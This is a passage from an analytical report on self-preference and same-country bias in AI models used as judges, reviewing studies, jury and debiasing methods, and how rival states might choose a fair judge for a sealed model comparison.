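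### Splitting the verdict into separate qualities

An attractive style can influence a judge's view of everything else in an answer. To limit this, Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn. The answer that won on at least three of the five qualities won the comparison.

Yang and colleagues report results for four judges that strongly favoured their own answers: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models. The bias fell for all four, by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at identifying clearly better answers. Much of that average comes from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from +0.31 to about +0.09. The average reduction for the other three was about 19% if the 31.5% is the mean of the four percentages, or about 10% if it is the fall in the mean bias, so most of their bias remained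 either way. The researchers give no results for judges that underrate their own answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the method might not bring those closer to neutral.

Taking a majority over five qualities does not reduce a bias by itself and can increase it. If a judge picks its own answer 60% of the time on each quality, and the five choices are independent, that answer will win at least three of the five 68% of the time. The method works only if the judge favors its own answer less when asked about each quality separately.

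Pombal and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges on IFEval showed slightly more self-preference when they ruled on one criterion at a time than when they ruled on all the criteria at once. The researchers suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer.

### What a jury can outvote

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges by averaging or majority vote. It should reduce self-preference because only one judge, or a few if the jury includes models from the same family, would have this bias toward any given answer.

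In an invented example, five judges, including Cedar, vote by majority on criteria that Cedar's answers have failed. Cedar passes all its own failures, and each of the other four judges passes 10% of them by mistake. If those mistakes are independent, at least two of the four will also pass the answer on 5.2% of the criteria, so the jury wrongly passes 5.2%, compared with 100% if Cedar judged alone. Replacing Cedar with a fifth judge that has the same 10% error rate would lower the figure to 0.9%, so the jury greatly reduces Cedar's influence but does not remove it completely.

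Now suppose the other four judges all make the same mistakes, passing the same 10% of the criteria and rejecting the rest. The jury then wrongly passes 10% however Cedar votes, so the four judges do no better on these criteria than one of them would alone.

Pombal and colleagues tested a jury made up of the largest judge from each of five model families. The table compares each member's self-preference ratio when judging alone with the ratio for the jury's majority verdicts on that model's answers.

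| Model | Code (LiveCodeBench): alone | Code: jury | Instructions (IFEval): alone | Instructions: jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

On code, the ratio fell clearly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, where there was less bias to remove, none of the changes was statistically significant.

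The jury's ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems, because GPT-5 had only one of the five votes and the ratio also depends on how hard a model's failures are to spot. Among the four models whose failure counts appeared earlier, the jury's ratio falls as the number of failed tests rises. Maverick's ratio of 0.48 probably reflects mistakes that are easier to see rather than prejudice against Llama models. Much of GPT-5's ratio may likewise reflect subtle mistakes that fooled several judges.

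The five judges did share errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, so any "pass" was wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that would be zero if the judges had erred independently, was 0.15 on code (1,850 items) and 0.31 on IFEval (only 60 items). The researchers conclude that shared errors explain part of the self-preference that remains after a majority vote. Adding judges from other developers may not solve this, because strong models from different developers also make similar mistakes.

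It is unclear what makes one jury fairer than another. Pombal and colleagues attribute fairness mainly to the members' accuracy and, to a lesser extent, to the number of model families. But their regression uses the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their combined verdict, and juries with more accurate members also had higher average ratios. More usefully, self-preference on IFEval fell when the researchers removed criteria on which the judges often disagreed. A program can remove such criteria without anyone reading the answers, although this may remove the hardest parts of the test.

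Juries can also be unfair to candidates without a judge on the panel. If each of five judges adds 5 points to its own model's score, averaging gives each of those models 1 extra point and every other candidate nothing.

### Pulling judges towards the average

A jury's average can also serve as a target for correcting its members. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, trained a small neural network to do this. Their method adapts Elo ratings, a system from chess in which each comparison changes a candidate's rating:

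new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The expected result is the chance of winning implied by the two current ratings, and K limits how much one comparison can change them. Normally K is constant and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment), the network sets K for each comparison and replaces the result with a number between 0 and 1. Its inputs are numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can give less weight to votes for text that resembles the judge's own. The network is trained without human verdicts, by bringing each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

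Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 and several GLM-4 models, served as both candidates and judges. Before the correction, judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. On 100 new prompts with human scores, the spread between judges shrank by 63%, and their average correlation with the human scores rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

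However, the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human scores. Anyone who can run all ten judges would do better to average them, but the correction might still be useful to someone who can run only one.

Agreement between judges is a risky target because a correction can increase it while making the judges agree less with people. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the spread between judges shrank slightly more, by 66%, but the correlation with human scores fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

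Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, moving every judge towards the average cannot increase the judges' total bias, but it may not reduce it. If three judges overrate a long-winded candidate by 6, 8 and 10 points, moving them all to the average leaves each 8 points too high, so the total is still 24. The researchers acknowledge this limit and warn that their method might reinforce a bias that most judges share.

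### One judge from each side

Averaging the results of judges from two rival developers can leave some bias if one judge favors its own developer's model more than the other does. Suppose judge A comes from the developer of model A, judge B comes from the developer of model B, and the models are equally good. A fair judge would give model A 50% of the wins. Judge A favors model A by 8 points, so it gives model A 58%. Judge B favors model B by 2 points, so it gives model A 48%. The average is 53%, so model A appears to be better.

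More generally, let q be model A's true share of wins, a the favour of judge A towards model A, and b the favour of judge B towards model B. Judge A reports q + a and judge B reports q − b, so:

- average = q + (a − b)/2
- gap between the reports = a + b

The average equals q only if the two biases are equal. The 10-point gap is the sum of the two biases, but it doesn't show how that sum is split between them. Every row below would produce the same reports of 58% and 48%.

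| Favour of judge A | Favour of judge B | True share for model A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 48% |
| 8 points | 2 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 5 points | 53% |
| 2 points | 8 points | 56% |
| 0 points | 10 points | 58% |

If neither judge underrates its own model, model A's true share lies between the two judges' estimates, and their average is wrong by at most half the gap, or 5 points. But recent judges have very unequal biases, and some underrate their own models. If judge B understates its own model's share by 4 points, then judge A overstates model A's share by 14 points, and the true share is 44%, below both estimates.

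A preference that both judges share does not affect the gap between them. Suppose model A writes longer answers and both judges add 6 points for that. They would report 64% and 54%, still 10 points apart, but their average would rise to 59%. Close agreement between rival judges therefore does not prove that they are right. Training them towards their average, as in UDA, would not remove the shared bias, because the average includes it.

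### Finding out which judge is biased

Questions with known answers can show how biased each judge is. Suppose the test includes 200 questions that only model A answers correctly and 200 that only model B does. A fair judge should choose model A on half of the 400. If judge A chooses it 232 times (58%) and judge B 192 times (48%), judge A favors model A by 8 points and judge B favors model B by 2. On the open questions, subtracting 8 points from model A's share under judge A and adding 2 points to its share under judge B gives 50% in both cases.

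The two groups of questions need to be the same size. If model A were right on 300 of the 400, an unbiased judge that made random mistakes would choose it less than 75% of the time and would seem to favour model B. With equal groups, the mistakes in the two directions cancel out.

Even 400 questions may be too few. If each judge is wrong on a fifth of them, the 95% margin of error on each bias is about 4 points, which is too wide to measure a split of 8 and 2 precisely. With 1,600 questions it is about 2 points.

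The correction also assumes that a judge is as biased on open questions as on those with known answers, but self-preference often changes with the task. Comparing the gap between the judges on the two sets of questions partly tests this assumption. If the judges are 10 points apart on the open questions but only 4 points apart on those with known answers, their biases have changed and the correction is unsafe. Matching gaps are reassuring but not conclusive, because the judges' individual biases could change while their sum stays the same.

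In a sealed test, the program could hold the answer key, choose equal groups of questions and release only each judge's estimated bias and the averages, so neither state would have to read the other model's answers.

A judge shown to be neutral between the two models would also solve the problem. It would report 50% on the open questions, giving biases of 8 and 2 points without assuming that bias carries over from one kind of question to another. But a judge from a third developer is not necessarily neutral, because it may have been trained on one side's text or share one model's mistakes. If it had an unnoticed bias of 3 points towards model A, it would report 53% and appear to confirm the misleading average. It would therefore also need testing on questions with known answers, and on open questions that people from both sides can grade.

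## Would a judge built in one state favour that state's model?

A sealed test between two rival states needs a judge, and the best one available may come from a developer in one of them. The other state can object that this judge will favour the home side. The objection rests on four premises:

1. Judges favour models from their own developer.
2. The favour extends to models from other developers in the same country.
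3. It survives in technical grading, such as checking code or mathematics.
4. It is large and consistent enough to change a result.

The objection depends on all four premises if the judge comes from a different developer in the same country as the home candidate's, but it doesn't depend on the second if one developer built both. A developer could also deliberately train a judge to favour one side, and that bias could be stronger than any unplanned bias that has been measured.

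The first premise is true of many judges but not all. Every model family in *Who Judges Matters* scored a few points higher with its own judge, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down in open-ended comparisons. People often take the second premise for granted, but it has had far less attention.

### What a test of the second premise needs

Same-country preference is a judge's tendency to overrate models from other developers in its own country. None of the studies described so far was designed to measure it. A clean test needs at least two developers in each country, so that no judge has to grade its own family.

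The four families in *Who Judges Matters* meet this condition. Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) are American, and Qwen (Alibaba) and Yi (01.AI) are Chinese. With Qwen and Llama as the judges, and Yi and Gemma as the candidates, the calculation would be:

same-country preference = (Qwen's support for Yi − Llama's support for Yi) − (Qwen's support for Gemma − Llama's support for Gemma)

Each candidate's quality cancels within its bracket, as in any fixed-answer comparison, leaving the sum of Qwen's bias towards Yi and Llama's bias towards Gemma. Using other pairs of judges, one from each country, gives three more estimates.

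The study did not analyse its results by country. Its averages for "the other three judges" combine one judge from the candidate's own country with two from abroad, so any difference between domestic and foreign judges is hidden. Yi, for example, received an average support of 0.421 from Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The average would be the same whether all three judges gave it 0.421 or Qwen gave it 0.461 and the two American judges each gave it 0.401, a preference of six points.

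Even a full analysis of these four families would prove little. Four families can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the split by country would show the largest effect one time in three by chance.

### An American and a Chinese judge on the same answers

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right design, although it studied a different question, whether models treat countries evenly. Seven models analysed invented breaches of international law, each in two versions with the aggressor and the victim swapped. In one pair, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians in the first version, and Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russians in the second. A judge compared the two analyses and scored how unevenly the model had treated the two countries, from 0 (no difference) to 15.

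Claude Opus 4.5 was the main judge. As a check, GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored the same pairs. Neither judge's developer had a model among the candidates, so self-preference and family preference could not affect the result.

The table shows how much more unevenly each model treated countries in real conflict or tension than it did fictional or uncontested ones. A higher figure is worse.

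| Candidate | Country of developer | Figure from Claude | Figure from GLM | GLM minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20B | United States | 0.78 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | France | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 1.32 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 1.73 | 1.59 | −0.14 |
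| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 2.12 | 2.17 | +0.05 |

GLM, the Chinese judge, and Claude, the American one, both gave the Chinese models the three worst figures. On average, GLM's figures were 0.13 points lower than Claude's for the Chinese models and 0.02 lower for the American ones. This difference of 0.11 points is in the direction expected from same-country preference, but the individual figures have margins of error of about 0.2 to 0.6 points, and most of the difference comes from MiniMax.

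These figures would not show a favour that GLM extended to Chinese models on every question, because subtracting one set of scores from the other would cancel it out. But the raw scores suggest that any such favour was also small. GLM judged all seven models more harshly than Claude did, by 1.52 to 2.17 points on the countries in conflict or tension. Even if all the Chinese models were at the lower end of that range and all the American ones at the upper end, the advantage to the Chinese models would be only 0.65 points on a 15-point scale.

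This is the most relevant evidence on the second premise, and it points against a large effect. But it covers only one judge from each country, so a difference between GLM and Claude could come from traits of those two models rather than from where they were built. GLM also agreed with human annotators less than Claude did. The judges compared two answers from the same model for consistency, which leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two rival models.

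### GPT-5 against Qwen under twelve judges

The HealthBench scores from Pombal and colleagues allow another limited test, because nine of the twelve judges are American and three are Chinese. As before, a judge's mark for a model is how many points above or below the five-judge reference it scored that model, after correction for the judge's general leniency.

Suppose GPT-5 and Qwen 3 235B were the two states' entries. The reference gives GPT-5 71.2 points out of 100 and Qwen 60.5, a lead of 10.7. The table shows the lead each judge would have reported, calculated from its marks for the two models, with the least accurate judges first.

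| Judge | Country of developer | Rulings that match the reference | Mark for GPT-5 | Mark for Qwen 3 235B | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | United States | 71% | −12.5 | −5.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | United States | 77% | −8.1 | −2.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | China | 77% | −7.4 | −2.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | China | 81% | −6.4 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 83% | −7.5 | −2.3 | 5.5 |
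| Llama 4 Scout | United States | 83% | −5.2 | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | United States | 84% | +1.0 | +0.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 86% | +4.6 | +1.1 | 14.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 87% | −2.0 | −0.3 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 88% | +1.9 | +1.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 90% | −3.3 | −1.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | China | 94% | −0.4 | +0.2 | 10.1 |

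Every judge put the American model, GPT-5, ahead, including all three Qwen judges. The smallest lead came from an American judge. Qwen 3 235B, judging a comparison between itself and GPT-5, gave GPT-5 a lead of 10.1 points, close to the reference.

The judges divide by accuracy, and each group includes judges from both countries. The six least accurate put GPT-5 between 3.5 and 6.6 points ahead, and the other six put it between 8.9 and 14.3 points ahead. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 4B, which come from rival countries, marked GPT-5 down by almost the same amount. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, two of the more accurate judges, both marked the large Qwen model up by about a point, while the two smaller Qwen models marked it down by more than two.

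A plausible explanation is that unsure judges make more random rulings, which pull every score towards the middle. GPT-5 has the highest reference score, so it loses the most. Qwen 3 235B is third and loses less, so GPT-5's lead over it shrinks.

The judge's country makes almost no difference to the averages. GPT-5's average lead was 7.4 points with the seven American judges from developers other than OpenAI and 7.6 points with the three Chinese judges, all Qwen models. If either group favoured its own country's models, the lead should have been smaller with the Qwen judges.

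This is weak evidence. Qwen is the only Chinese family, so the Chinese judges were grading a model from their own family, and the data can't show how they would treat another Chinese developer's model. There are also only three Chinese judges, so an unusual result for one of them could hide a real preference. The accuracy column is partly circular, because it compares the judges with a reference that five of them, including Qwen 3 235B and Claude Sonnet, helped decide by vote. Claude Haiku and Llama 4 Scout are almost equally accurate by this measure, yet their leads are five points apart, so accuracy doesn't fully explain the leads.

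### Relatives across borders

A preference for models from the same country would also need a cause, such as training data, style or mistakes that two companies share. Companies in the same country might share these if they use the same local text or hire from the same teams, but companies in different countries can share them too.

Some of the reasoning models in Chen and colleagues' experiments were Meta's Llama models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so they derive from both an American and a Chinese model. If preference leakage also occurs between models from different countries, a DeepSeek judge could favour such a model over one from another Chinese company.

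Strong models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. The models' training text and the questions they get wrong are probably more useful for predicting which candidates a judge will favour than where their developers are based.

### Political views differ by country

A model's country of origin clearly matters in one area, disputes between the United States and China. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models about seven such disputes, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade. Some models agree with almost any statement, so the researchers also asked a reversed version of each question. A model that agreed with both versions scored zero, and only a consistent position counted as a leaning.

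On a scale from −2 (strongly pro-China) to +2 (strongly pro-US), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all five were below zero. The five American models averaged +0.12, with some above zero and some below. The gap was widest on Taiwan (1.50 points) and close to zero on the role of the dollar (0.14).

The evidence from ratings of political leaders is less clear. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. Mistral, a French model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. DeepSeek therefore appears to favour its home country if we compare its ratings of Xi with other models' ratings of him, but not if we compare them with its own ratings of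 Macron. The results for model families also changed depending on whether the comparison was within one judge or across judges.

On broader moral questions, Chinese models seem to answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two values surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models' answers were closer to the Americans'. On questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, this tilt was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced it only slightly.

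Shared training text is one likely reason. Chang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reported training on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages in which 46% of documents are in English and less than 6% are in Chinese. If a judge's preferences come from its training text, American and Chinese judges may share many of them.

### Judging an opinion is different from holding one

A model with a political leaning may still label other models' answers accurately. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the most pro-US of the eleven models, to label the 1,505 answers that were not in the required format. They then had a Chinese model label the same answers. The two judges gave the same label 97.9% of the time.

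The task was easier than that percentage suggests. About 7% of all the answers in the study were neutral or refused to take a side, and only slightly more than that went to the judge, so most of the judged answers were probably easy to label as neutral. But agreement corrected for chance was also high, at 0.89 out of 1, and the small remaining difference was less than 3% of one step on the scale. On 150 of the harder cases, GPT-4o-mini matched a human's label 83% of the time and reversed the direction of the answer only 5% of the time.

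A judge can label an answer as pro-China without approving of it, so its own views have more room to affect ratings of how good or convincing the answer is. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to these ratings. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and the French model Mistral wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, and each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement.

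When a statement's author was not named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and author. In the University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale concludes that "there is no LLM war of ideologies."

Taiwan was an exception. DeepSeek's average agreement with statements on Taiwan was 92% for its own and only 56% for Grok's. DeepSeek was reacting at least partly to what the statements said, since the examples from Grok that the researchers examined argued for Taiwan's independence. A preference for Chinese models over American ones would not explain why DeepSeek agreed much more with statements by o3-mini, which is also American, at 83%.

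### When the judge sees a nationality

Germani and Spitale also attached false authors to the statements. All four judges agreed less with the same text when the label named "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek, the Chinese judge, whose agreement fell by 6 points on average compared with unlabelled text, and by 24 points on international politics. On the same topics, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok and 3 for o3-mini, while Mistral's fall of about 5 points was not statistically significant.

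DeepSeek's written reasoning helps explain this. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was labelled "a person", but 0% when the label was "a person from China". Its reason for the 0% was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, so it seems to have judged whether the view suited the author. On the war in Gaza, by contrast, the Chinese label raised DeepSeek's agreement by about a point, and an American label lowered it by slightly more.

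Labels that named the model did not lead judges to favour models from their own state either. Grok agreed less with political statements labelled as DeepSeek's, but so did DeepSeek. Three of the four judges gave lower ratings overall to text labelled as their own. An "own" label raised ratings of story ingredients and research proposals, perhaps because those judges mostly rated quality instead of agreement.

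Country names in an answer can also affect a judge's verdict. Abboud and colleagues repeated part of their test with the names of the countries in conflict hidden from the judges. The scores for unevenness hardly changed, but Claude's view of which country an analysis favoured did. When an analysis leaned one way in a scenario involving the United States, Claude named the United States as the favoured side 79% of the time with the names visible and 54% with them hidden. The difference could reflect prejudice, or real knowledge of the countries that Claude couldn't use when the names were hidden.

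None of these effects supports the second premise. The results for DeepSeek suggest that a judge told the developer's nationality might even penalise its own state's model. A sealed test can avoid this problem by keeping names and nationalities out of the prompt.

### The language of the test

The language of an answer is still visible when names are hidden. Guey and colleagues asked their questions in both English and Mandarin, and all eleven models leaned further towards China in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. This was about as large as the gap between the Chinese and American models. Asking in Portuguese shifted the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

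Lim and Röttger (2026) found a more varied pattern in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, which used 36,000 requests to write about 60 political issues. Language had more influence than the developer's country on China-related issues, particularly sovereignty and human rights, but the developer's country was a better predictor on American government and foreign policy.

These studies measured the models' own opinions, so they can't show whether a judge grades an answer differently because it is in Chinese. It might, even on a technical question, because a judge that reads English better than Chinese may follow an English proof but lose track of a Chinese one. This error would depend on the answer's language and not on who built the candidate, but it would still hurt a side whose model answered in Chinese. Requiring both candidates to answer in the same language would remove this difference.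 One model may still write that language better than the other, so testers could also run the test in both languages and compare the results.

### Does any of this reach technical answers?

A proof or a computer program has no political content in itself, so national attitudes could influence a technical verdict only if the question or answer introduced them, for example if the question attributed a cyberattack to a named state. Abboud and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of a scenario for one country but not for the other in 22% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. The model was answering questions rather than grading answers, but a judge with the same habit might refuse to grade one side's answer properly. Replacing real countries with invented ones in the questions would reduce the risk.

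Pombal and colleagues' experiment on code is the relevant evidence for the remaining technical questions. The table shows, for each model that wrote code, how often GPT-5 as the judge marked a test as passed when the code had failed it. The last column gives the share of each model's failures that came from answers the judges in general found hard to assess.

| Author of the code | Country of developer | Failures that GPT-5 wrongly passed | Failures in hard-to-judge answers |
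|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 38.0% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 6.9% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 6.1% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 235B | China | 2.0% | 44% |
| Eight other models (average) | six American, two Chinese | 1.3% | 39% |

In the first four rows, GPT-5 was most lenient towards its own code, then towards code from its developer's other model, then from another American company's model, and least lenient towards code from the Chinese model. This order could look like bias towards its own developer and country.

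The last row contradicts that reading, because GPT-5 was stricter with the eight other models, which are mostly American, than with Qwen 3 235B. Even if it had caught every failure by the two small Qwen models, its error rate for the six American ones would average only 1.8%. Difficulty fits the error rates better. Apart from GPT-5's own code, the error rate rises with the share of hard-to-judge failures. The two models with almost equal shares, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet, also have almost equal error rates, although only gpt-oss-120B is related to GPT-5.

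On this evidence, GPT-5's leniency in code grading hardly extends to the other OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B. But as a judge, gpt-oss-120B passed roughly 40% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own and 3% of those by unrelated models. The 40% figure is partly inferred, because the family ratio that Pombal and colleagues report appears to include the judge's own code, contrary to their description. The high rate may mean that the two OpenAI models share blind spots, or that GPT-5's few failures are unusually subtle.

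The third premise therefore holds for a judge's own answers, but only inconsistently for its developer's other models. It has no clear support for models from other developers in the same country. *Who Judges Matters* did not test code or mathematics, so it cannot add evidence here.

### Large and consistent enough to change a result?

No judge's bias was large enough to reverse the wide true gap between GPT-5 and Qwen 3 235B. A smaller bias could reverse a closer contest from the same data, in which the American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, leads Qwen 3 235B by 2.5 points in the reference scores (63.0 to 60.5).

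Three American judges, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout, put the Chinese model ahead by about 0.4 points. GPT-5, also American, put the two models level. The three Chinese judges, all Qwen models, put the American model ahead by 0.4, 0.4 and 2.2 points. Gaps of 0.4 points are within the margin of error, so the judges with those gaps may not reliably prefer either model. Still, the choice of judge clearly can change which of two closely matched models ranks first, and in this comparison no judge put its own country's model ahead.

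Gemma 3 4B put gpt-oss-120B almost 12 points ahead of Qwen, overstating the American model's lead by 9 points. But it also marked GPT-5, another American model from the same developer, down by 12.5 points. The first result alone could have been mistaken for a bias towards American models, when Gemma 3 4B is a weak judge.

We cannot even tell from a judge's country whether it will overrate or underrate its own answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons of equally good answers, some judges from each country favoured their own answers and others marked them down.

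This is reassuring about judges in general, but two states would have to choose a particular one. If they chose GPT-5 to compare itself with Qwen 3 235B, its lead would grow from 10.7 to 14.3 points. That bias of 3.6 points would make GPT-5 win any comparison it should have lost by less than 3.6 points. So the objection is much stronger against a judge that grades its own developer's model than against one that is only from the same country as the model.

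### When extra credit hurts the home side

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a high score benefits the state whose model receives it. This is true when models compete for prestige or sales, and also in a safety test where the judge looks for dangerous answers, because a lenient judge would make the home model look safer than it is. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found such leniency when judges graded their own answers for risks to children.

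On a test of dangerous capabilities, a judge that raises its home model's score can hurt that model, because a high score counts against it. Suppose two states agree to restrict any model that scores above 60 on a set of questions about cyberattacks. An accurate judge would give state A's model 58 and state B's model 62, so only B's model would be restricted. A judge from state A that adds 4 points to the home model's score and takes 4 from its rival's would give A's model 62 and B's model 58, so the states would restrict A's model instead.

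| | State A's model | State B's model |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 58 | 62 |
| Score from state A's judge | 62 | 58 |
| Correct result | allowed | restricted |
| Result under this judge | restricted | allowed |

Both errors hurt state A. It has to restrict a model that kept to the agreement, and it fails to notice that state B's model broke it. State B might gladly accept such a judge.

State B should worry about a judge that underrates state A's models, since it could pass a model that is over the limit. This bias could well arise without anyone planning it, since some judges mark down their own answers. The two states need to agree on the consequences of a high score before they argue about whose judge to use.
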